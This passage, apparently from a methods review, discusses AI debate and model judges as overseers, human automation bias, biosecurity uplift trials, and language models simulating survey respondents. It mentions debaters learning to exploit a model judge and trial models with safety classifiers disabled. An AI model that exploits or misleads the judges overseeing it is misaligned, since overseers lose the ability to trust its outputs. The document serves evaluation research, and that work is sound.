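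The models had far less room to improve. The statements were about public facts, which were probably in the models' training data, and Carro and colleagues offer this as one reason for the difference. A high starting score also means that more right answers can be argued away. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and h the share of right answers that it overturns, then

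change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × h

Two judges who respond to arguments in the same way could produce the contrast in the paper's title if they start with different accuracy. Suppose, with invented rates, that debate corrects 40% of wrong answers and overturns 15% of right ones. A judge who starts at 41% accuracy then gains about 17 points, and one who starts at 85% loses about 7. The real changes were a gain of 16 points for people and a loss of 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

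The assigned beliefs are a partial check on this, because they brought the models' starting scores down to about 50%. At that level, the invented rates would give a gain of 12 or 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, but the other three models hardly changed. Without assigned beliefs, three small open models did worse after debate, and one fell from 72% to 48%. The starting score therefore probably doesn't explain everything.

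However, a model told to hold a belief may stick to it because it was told to. When Claude Sonnet 4's prompt contained a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. The prompt asked it to answer from that perspective but also to change its view if it met strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A better test would compare how often a person and a model given no belief switch answers, both on questions they each got wrong at first and on questions they each got right. Since models without an assigned belief were rarely wrong, this test would need harder questions or many more of them.

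Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the stories from the judges, so no judge could know the answers in advance. In that study, the model gained as much from debate as people did. Together, the studies give good evidence that debate can help laypeople, but they don't establish that models are worse at learning from it.

### Predicting an overseer or replacing one

Whether a more accurate judge is a better stand-in depends on what it is for. A developer who wants to know how human reviewers will perform needs a model that makes the same mistakes as they do, about as often. Gemini 3 Flash, at 93%, would be a terrible guide to people who score 41% on the same questions. (Simulated users who know more than the customers they play cause similar trouble.)

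In Rahman and colleagues' study, personas made model judges more accurate in debates but no better at predicting people's verdicts. The researchers had models judge the same claims as the human participants and counted how often the verdicts matched. In debates, plain models agreed with people 67.9% of the time, while models given the personas of those same people agreed 66.1% of the time.

Even the plain model's 67.9% agreement with individuals is only about 10 points higher than we would expect from two judges whose mistakes are unrelated. Two such judges, each right 70% of the time, will agree on 58% of true-or-false claims (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Without a self-consistency baseline for these debates, nobody can say how much better a model could do.

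The personas raised the models' agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy, but they didn't make the models more realistic in debate. Using them could therefore distort a comparison between the two.

A judge that replaces human overseers only has to be right, including when the system it supervises is trying to mislead it; it doesn't have to resemble them. Good scores on COVID-19 claims or general science are limited evidence that it will be right, because the judge may already know those answers, and it won't in the cases where overseers are needed most. Debaters can also learn to exploit a model judge, just as models learn to exploit human raters. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters exploited a model judge, although the training also improved mathematical reasoning.

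A developer who has validated one model judge also can't assume that its successor will work the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced the judge with larger or newer models. Most upgrades from one version to the next brought no reliable improvement. Stronger judges were less swayed by the order and length of answers, but these biases didn't disappear.

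Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time, but three judges who always make the same mistakes will stay at 70%. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's votes, weighted by confidence, reached 65% accuracy after they read a debate, up from 46% before. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies made no significant gain, and going from three copies to seven didn't help. A company that replaces a varied group of reviewers with many copies of one model may lose the benefit of having a group.

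### Whether professionals behave like lay judges

Direct comparisons between lay and professional overseers of AI are rare, but experiments on professionals show which differences are likely to matter, most obviously expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but 20%, 25% and 46% respectively when it was wrong.

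A study of beginners would have correctly predicted that wrong advice harms experts, but overestimated the harm. It would also have given a good estimate of the effect of correct advice, so a researcher who looked only at cases with correct advice might wrongly conclude that experience doesn't matter.

Experts can also trust a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although the predictions were good. The radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, when these were partly based on X-ray features they had already seen. Laypeople have no diagnosis of their own to overvalue, so a study that used them could miss this mistake.

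*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Neither members of the public nor 1,345 civil servants followed advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human expert. But members of the public in one experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, and civil servants were not.

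The civil servants' results may reflect timing rather than profession. They took part shortly after a national scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually alert to the problem.

The quality of the AI system also changes how professionals work. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with a better AI system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one. Lay judges in a debate study know that one side is always wrong, so they are much less tempted to reduce their effort.

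Studies of programmers show how the setting can reverse a result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) found that freelancers with an AI assistant finished a small, standard programming task 56% faster than those without one. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025), 16 developers worked on projects they had contributed to for years and took 19% longer when they could use AI, partly because they had to check and correct what it wrote.

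Those tools are now very outdated, and the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to expertise alone. But a reviewer with years of knowledge about a project can notice faults that a newcomer wouldn't, and spends more time on the review as a result. An experiment on a new, self-contained task captures neither effect.

### Students and professional software engineers

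Software researchers have compared students with professionals because most of their experiments use students. In *Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?*, Salman, Misirli and Juristo (2015) had both groups write code with their usual approach and with test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test before the code that must pass it. The groups differed somewhat when using their usual approach, but produced code of similar quality when using test-driven development, which was new to both.

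That is encouraging for studies of oversight methods such as debate, which almost nobody has used at work, but less so for a study of ordinary code review, where professionals have had years to form habits.

In *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software*, Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) found that the effect of a program's design reversed with the programmer's experience. They had 99 professional consultants and 59 students make changes to one of two versions of the same program. One version kept most of the decisions in a single place, and the other spread them across many small parts. Senior consultants worked faster on the spread-out version, but students and junior consultants had serious trouble understanding it and did far better on the centralized one.

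An explanation that spells out every step of an AI system's work could likewise help students and slow down senior engineers. Junior professionals may not be better stand-ins than students, since they resembled the students in this experiment.

### Accountability, time pressure and rare errors

Real overseers may lose their jobs, or harm somebody, if they miss a serious mistake. Researchers sometimes imitate this pressure by telling participants that they will have to justify their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on automation. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found no significant effect from a similar treatment on airline pilots, but pilots who already felt personally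 accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

The student result may overstate what a company would gain by making its reviewers accountable, because many professionals already feel accountable. But the pilot study was small and could have missed a modest effect.

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more common. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). In 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct assessment after receiving wrong AI advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the experts appeared to rely more heavily on the wrong advice when it happened. A study that only counts right and wrong verdicts would miss this heavier reliance.

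The most serious difference between a study and real oversight may be how often there is a problem to catch. Assigned debates and consultancies show the judge a false answer every time or half the time, and Recchia and colleagues' model was wrong on a quarter of the questions. An overseer of a good system might see one dangerous action in several thousand harmless ones.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how the rarity of cancer affects experts' ability to detect it. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing that half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. The images and level of expertise were the same, so a laboratory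 study would have understated the miss rate by more than half, even with suitable participants.

A developer can test AI oversight the same way, by adding known bad outputs to the queue its reviewers already work through. These outputs would have to be rare enough not to change what reviewers expect, which makes the test slow. At one planted output a day, collecting 100 would take over three months, and if the true miss rate were 30%, the estimate would still be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

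## When students can stand in for people who might misuse a model

Nobody can check directly whether volunteers are good stand-ins for people who want to carry out a biological attack, because researchers can't recruit such people for comparison. When students stand in for radiologists or engineers, researchers can hire some and compare them with the students.

An uplift trial measures how much AI access helps its volunteers. Applying the result to malicious novices requires a separate argument about how they differ from the volunteers and how those differences affect the estimate.

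### The largest laboratory trial

In February 2026, the research organization Active Site published a trial by Hong and colleagues in which volunteers, mostly undergraduates, attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow, a safe model of work an attacker might attempt. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed this workflow, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

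This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. On the one core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

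After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to substantial help, but a fivefold or tenfold gain is unlikely.

A task can also be too easy to show uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Within two attempts, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it finished the task, which left little room for AI to improve the success rate. Experts had also helped people who got stuck. The paper recommends dividing a task into segments that every volunteer attempts, even after failing an earlier one. That gives researchers more outcomes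 to compare when few people finish the whole task.

### Why a computer-based study found more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, found a much larger effect. Novices answered hard biology questions and did programming tasks at a computer. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the results section labels that interval as one for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If accuracy starts at 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives

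new odds = 4.16 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.22

new accuracy = 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%

That fits the reported accuracy, so 4.16 is almost certainly the odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, which is the figure to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.42. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates differ more when success is common. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the rise from 55% to 69% made success 1.25 times as likely, but the odds ratio was 1.8.

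Both studies can be right, because the volunteers had to do different things with the model's help. Someone answering a question at a computer can submit the model's answer. The novices would often have done better that way. On one set of questions, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice by hand. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows good technique.

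*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But AI didn't help on every computer-based task. On one long task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those with AI scored about the same as those without (53% and 58%). Some of AI's usual benefit may therefore come from finding the right source.

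Bad advice from the models, as well as a lack of manual skill, held novices back in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, so this obstacle could disappear quickly.

### Who counts as a novice

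In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 participants write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. Those in the nuclear group needed no relevant courses and could have taken at most two.

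Gupta and colleagues argue that people with no training couldn't act on a model's guidance, so AI adds little risk in their case. People with more training can already do much of the work, so including them in a study would make it hard to distinguish their existing ability from help from AI.

| Study | Who counted as a novice | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of hands-on experience of the relevant techniques | Mostly undergraduates; half from biological fields |
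| *LLM Novice Uplift* | People with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, by their own account | Programmers and people from fields such as English; some had experience of testing language models |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift* | People with no laboratory experience | Employees of a national laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with some relevant coursework but no completed degree (except in the nuclear group) | Volunteers recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media |

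Under these rules, a philosophy graduate who has never studied biology and a biology graduate who has hardly worked in a laboratory could both join Hong and colleagues' trial. Neither could join Gupta and colleagues' biological group, because the philosophy graduate would know too little and the biology graduate would be overqualified.

The choice of participants matters if AI helps some novices more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect, but they could check this on only one task, and their trial was small for detecting such a difference. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many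 people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to make participants think like attackers. Each received a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker, with a life story, motives and a budget, and had six hours to write a plan. Some used the model from the start. The rest worked without it on the first day, and about half of them returned for a second day to revise their plans with the model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

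Uplift counted as material only if a rating rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. The developers then added safeguards, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The strict test protects against false alarms but also makes real uplift easier to miss. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day of work. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the results depend on experts' guesses about what would have worked.

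### How volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers differ from attackers in many ways that affect how often they succeed. The effect on uplift is less obvious, because most of these differences change results both with and without AI.

| How volunteers differ | Likely error in the estimated uplift | Can a trial vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker motive | Too low, if motivated people get more out of AI | Partly, with rewards for success |
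| Less persistence | Too low for most attackers; too high for those who would eventually succeed anyway | Yes, with more time and attempts |
| Free equipment and materials | Too high if attackers can't get them; too low if AI would help them do so | Partly, with different budgets in a planning exercise |
| No teammates | Too high for groups that include an expert; too low for groups of novices who use AI well together | Yes, by assigning people to work alone or in teams |
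| Different prior skill | Too low if attackers know enough to use the advice better; too high if they don't need it | Yes, by recruiting people at several levels |
| Little practice with AI | Too low for attackers who use AI well | Yes, by randomly assigning training |

**Motive.** Hong and colleagues paid volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In the computer-based study, most people who answered the written questions got the same hourly pay however well they did. The researchers saw this as an advantage because it gave participants without AI little reason to cheat.

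*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which revises the interview study described earlier, discusses the same trade-off. Rewards bring volunteers' motivation closer to an attacker's, but they also tempt the control group to use AI secretly, which would make the uplift look smaller. Only four people in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Some practitioners recommend an amnesty at the end of a trial so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

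No reward can give volunteers an attacker's wish to kill people, and volunteers assigned an imaginary profile are only pretending. But attackers aren't necessarily more effective than volunteers. Some may be impulsive or badly organized, while most of Hong and colleagues' volunteers came to a laboratory five days a week for eight weeks.

**Persistence.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it. The difference is 5 points after one attempt. After ten independent attempts, 40% of people without AI and 65% of those with it have succeeded at least once, a difference of 25 points. After 50 attempts, nearly everyone in both groups has succeeded, and the difference shrinks to 7 points.

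A short trial could understate or overstate the uplift for a persistent attacker. The ratio between the groups' success rates only falls with more attempts, from 2 after one to 1.6 after ten and 1.1 after 50. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real people learn from their failures and some give up. Researchers should record every attempt so that others can estimate the results of a longer trial.

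**Money.** Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial didn't test whether people could set one up and obtain materials. If only one attacker in ten could do this, with or without AI, an uplift of 10 percentage points in the laboratory would be an uplift of 1 point overall. If AI also helped people do this, the trial would miss part of its effect. For safety and legal reasons, researchers can usually study this stage only on paper.

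**Teamwork.** Hong and colleagues' volunteers worked alone, which suits a study of isolated attackers. A group with an expert may gain less from AI because it already has someone to ask. An earlier study by the research organization RAND, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference between the two conditions. That is a small sample, and larger team trials are expensive because each team provides only one result, however many members it has.

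**Skill with AI.** In the computer-based study, models alone often beat the people using them, which is the clearest sign that volunteers don't get all they could from a model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete beginner to gain little at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

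The laboratory trial offers little support for this. Neither previous experience with AI nor heavier use during the trial predicted more success on the one task the researchers could analyse. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used AI, and people who were struggling may have used it most. Everyone received the same four hours of training before the trial. A better test would randomly assign some of the AI group to several weeks of training.

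### Whether students give a cautious bound

Students have several advantages over a typical lone attacker. Hong and colleagues' volunteers had equipment, materials and no need for secrecy, and the researchers had turned off the models' safety classifiers, which are programs meant to block dangerous answers. If few students succeed with these advantages, an isolated novice without them should succeed even less often. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so a cautious developer could assume 13%.

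This argument is reasonable for success rates, but it doesn't apply to uplift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises students' success rate from 60% to 65% and attackers' from 5% to 30%. Students do better both with and without AI, so their success rate is a safe upper bound on the attackers'. But AI adds only 5 percentage points for students and 25 for attackers. A developer who took the students' gain as an upper bound would badly underestimate how much the model helps attackers.

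The argument has limits even as a bound on success. Volunteers could work only during study hours and weren't allowed to read up on the tasks at home, whereas an attacker could spend years preparing. An average also hides the results of the most capable people, who matter most when one success could be a disaster. And a trial covers only one way of doing harm. A practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study warned that finding no uplift for one way doesn't rule it out for others.

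Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. I agree when it comes to the most determined attackers, but students do seem to give a fair bound on how often an unprepared novice working alone would succeed in a few weeks with the same models. Developers should decide separately what rate is acceptable, before they see the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

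### How quickly the results age

According to one practitioner, people often don't distinguish between how much a model helps users now and how much it would help them a few years after release, once they have become better at using AI. A trial measures the first, but the second matters more for a model with downloadable weights, because its developer can't withdraw it.

The AI system may change during a trial. Another practitioner noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests, although its name was the same. Hong and colleagues deliberately gave their AI group new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. They therefore tested access to a changing set of models, which is realistic but makes their result harder to compare with other studies.

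Once a trial is over, repeating it with a newer model means recruiting new people, and by then the public may also have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published six months later. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues could show that newer models gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. The finding that AI made little difference to completion is therefore poor evidence about current models. (The template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would at least keep the models' date attached to the claim.)

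Researchers who keep their transcripts can update part of a result without rerunning the study by putting the volunteers' old questions to a new model. This shows whether the new model gives better advice, but not whether a novice could follow that advice or would have asked the same next question after a better answer.

The comparison group also varies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning exercise with 20 participants, in which ten used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. No group had only the internet. This design makes sense for estimating how much danger releasing Beam would add, since an attacker could already use Kimi K3.

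But Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The exercise can't show this, because the two groups would score about the same even if both models helped people enormously. With ten people in each group, the exercise could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, and the results included a significant outlier.

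To measure both how much a new model helps and how much it adds to what is already available, developers need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with existing models, and one with the new model. If they compare each release only with the last, small increases could add up to a large one without any single trial causing concern.

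## When language models answer surveys and ratings in place of people

Repeating an uplift trial for each new model means recruiting new volunteers. A language model can fill in a questionnaire a thousand times in an afternoon, so simulated respondents are attractive for studies that mainly collect answers, such as studies of how harmful a chatbot's reply seems or whether a warning label makes people more careful.

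### From profile to average

To simulate a respondent, a researcher gives a model a written profile, the question and any treatment, has it produce one or more answers, and combines the answers. Li and Ji based the profiles in their climate study on data from real participants. One profile described a 39-year-old American man with a college education who placed himself at 87 on a scale from extremely liberal (0) to extremely conservative (100). He owned a freezer and a vacuum cleaner, and thought that 51% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. If the real participant had been in a treatment group, the prompt also included the text that group read.

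The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the prompt, and a program samples from them, so the answer for this man can change from one run to the next. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) therefore treats each simulated answer, Y\*, as a random quantity whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt template, the decoding settings, the person's traits and the experimental condition. The best-known decoding setting is temperature. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at higher values it gives unlikely answers more often.

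The researcher can draw several answers for each profile, then compare the conditions:

simulated effect = average Y\* with the treatment − average Y\* without it

Sampling more responses from the model makes this estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the effect in people. If a model overstates an effect by 5 points, the estimate from a million responses will still be about 5 points too high. A narrow confidence interval around a simulated effect is therefore not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

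### The first silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person life stories based on real survey respondents and had it answer as each of them. They called the result a silicon sample. They reasoned that a model trained on many people's writing contains many different biases, so a suitable life story might bring out the biases of a particular group.

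Argyle and colleagues proposed four tests of "algorithmic fidelity". Readers shouldn't be able to tell simulated answers from human ones. The answers should also fit the life story given to the model, follow naturally from the prompt, and show the same relationships between opinions, behaviour and background as human answers do. They concluded that GPT-3 passed all four on American politics. But none of the tests checks how answers change when a researcher changes something, which is what an experiment measures.

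Economists were interested in experiments from the start. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using models much as economists use *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who rationally pursues their own goals. A researcher gives the model some money, information and preferences, and sees what it chooses. Their simulations of several well-known experiments gave qualitatively similar results to the originals. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company known for such simulations.)

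In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) ran four classic experiments with language models simulating the participants. Recent models reproduced the established findings in three, which concerned bargaining over money, reading confusing sentences and obeying orders to give electric shocks. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which people's guesses about an obscure quantity vary widely but their average may be close to the truth. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers too accurate to resemble people's guesses, a fault Aher and colleagues named "hyper-accuracy distortion".

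Hyper-accuracy is a serious problem for safety studies because they are often about how people behave when they don't know something. A simulated patient may recognize a false medical claim that many real patients would believe. For the same reason, model judges that could already answer the questions were poor stand-ins for lay judges.

### What a correlation of 0.85 leaves out

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated participants in each condition, and the differences between its simulated conditions had a correlation of 0.85 with those in the human data, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

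GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these studies. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, addresses this with studies that nobody had published or posted online before the training data ended. The correlation remained high for those studies, so GPT-4's predictions didn't depend only on memorized results.

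However, a correlation doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three warnings make 1, 2 and 4 more people in every 100 check an AI system's answer, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, although every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4's estimates were also about twice the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* paper for a general audience. Halving the estimates would correct them only if the next study had the same ratio, and the ratio was much larger in Park and colleagues' five experiments.

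Pooling 70 experiments may also make the model look more accurate than it is. If some experiments have large effects and others small ones, a model can have a high correlation just by distinguishing the two kinds, even if it can't rank the messages within one experiment. A safety team choosing among 50 warnings needs that ranking. The *Nature* paper includes a closer test of this ability with 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments, and the correlations were lower.

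Even so, GPT-4 predicted the megastudies' results about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts, which a team without time for a pilot study would otherwise have to rely on. According to Bickley, combining the expert forecasts with the model's predictions was more accurate than using either alone. The same ability could help someone choose harmful messages. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine.

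### Too little variety

Simulated respondents tend to resemble one another more than people do. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) describes this problem in GPT-3.5.

Suppose 60% of older rural voters oppose a policy and 40% of young city-dwellers do. Even if a model's probabilities matched these figures exactly, at temperature zero it would answer "oppose" for every older rural voter and "support" for every young city-dweller. The gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 100, and the dissenters in each group would disappear. A higher temperature restores some variation, but only at random, so it wouldn't show, for example, that the dissenting rural voters are mostly former nurses.

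Researchers call the loss of differences within a group flattening. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that simulated personas can become caricatures of the groups they represent, and that the spread of opinion can be wrong even when the average looks plausible. Average effects seem less vulnerable to this problem. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted the results of the 70 experiments fairly well across American demographic groups, though somewhat more accurately for white people and Republicans. For safety ratings, the spread of opinion often matters more than the average, because majority labels already hide disagreement.

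Models also have trouble with moderators, which are factors, such as expertise, that change the size or direction of an effect. Simulation has performed worst here, so simulated experts may not be able to fill the gap in a study that recruited only novices. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a test by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), several models reproduced the direction of effects on how accurate people thought a claim was, but the size of the effects and which people responded most differed between models.

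### One silicon sample, 252 versions

A researcher has to choose a model, a temperature, how much background to include and whether to ask questions together or separately. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much these choices matter. The human data were 85 people's answers to questions about whether people get what they deserve and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Combining nine models with different settings produced 252 versions of the same silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents.

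The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants, while the correlation in the simulated samples ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version of GPT-3.5 came very close to the human result, with 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but its correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

Some of this spread may come from the small number of profiles. When Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in two, the halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulated samples' typical error of 0.26. But 232 versions gave a usable correlation, and by a rough calculation, the correlations from that many independent human studies of this size would range only from about −0.05 to 0.5. The simulated results spread much further.

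Cummins then returned to one of Argyle and colleagues' studies, which used GPT-3 to predict each of a person's survey answers from the others and checked whether the relationships between variables matched those in the human data. The original GPT-3 answers gave a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 versions of the simulation on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that produced enough usable answers gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on which defensible settings they chose, researchers could have reported that simulation works well or that it barely works.

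No version was best at everything. Those that ranked individuals more accurately on the first scale tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the two scales. Choosing a version on a small sample didn't help, because the one that did best on one half of the 85 people missed the correlation by 0.003 in that half and by 0.38 in the other. With the 500 respondents, the chosen version performed much more consistently (0.88, then 0.80). Cummins recommends deciding in advance which human result the simulation has to match, and reporting the results of all plausible versions.

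### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

In Li and Ji's climate study, choosing the settings whose answers looked most human made most estimates of effects worse. A prompt that had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The overall error was still 5.4 to 5.8 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 points for ordinary regressions.

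A researcher who looked only at individual answers wouldn't reliably have chosen this prompt. The prompt also exaggerated the link between belief and action the most. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with a 2010 consumer experiment whose data had never been public, and found that writing out reasoning before answering could make the distribution of answers less like the human one.

Realism and accuracy were also mismatched across countries. Li and Ji listed the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic and the ten where its simulated effects were most accurate. Only three countries were on both lists, and two random lists of ten from the 62 countries would share one or two on average. Realism and accuracy were also weakly related in two further experiments with 20,785 participants.

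To test what the models were responding to, Li and Ji rewrote three of the treatments, sometimes to argue for the opposite conclusion. Simulated beliefs and policy views mostly shifted in the expected direction, but simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. A model could therefore give a plausible figure for how many people will act on a message even if that figure doesn't depend on what the message argues.

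A model by Perkowski (2025), which Hullman and colleagues set out, shows why good answers and good effects can come apart. It splits a simulated answer into parts:

simulated answer = human answer + error for this person + error for this condition + noise

Each simulated person can take part in both conditions, so the personal error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. On average,

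simulated effect = true effect + (error with treatment − error without treatment)

Perkowski's "treatment-invariant simulation assumption" is that the errors for the two conditions are equal, so they cancel and leave only the true effect. The equations also require the two kinds of error to be additive. If a prompt distorts some people's answers more than others', those extra distortions have to average out too.

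### When the treatment changes the respondent

A model's errors may differ between conditions because a treatment in the prompt can change who the model is simulating (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Intervention*).

Their example is a test of two AI health coaches, one technical and one more general. The researcher tells the model to play a 30-year-old man talking to each coach, but doesn't say whether he exercises. The model may respond to the technical coach as a serious athlete would, because athletes are the people who usually receive technical advice in its training data. With the general coach, it may play someone less active. If the man talking to the general coach is happier, that coach may be better, or less active men may just be easier to please.

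Each arrow in this small diagram means "influences":

- **Everyday life:** traits → treatment; traits → answer; treatment → answer
- **Randomized experiment:** traits → answer; treatment → answer
- **Simulation:** treatment → imagined traits → answer; treatment → answer

In everyday life, people's traits affect both what happens to them and how they respond, so comparing athletes who chose one coach with office workers who chose another is misleading. Random assignment prevents traits from affecting which coach a person gets. In a simulation, the model infers from the coach what kind of person would have that coach, because it learned from everyday life. It does this even though the researcher chooses which coach appears in the prompt, as in a randomized experiment.

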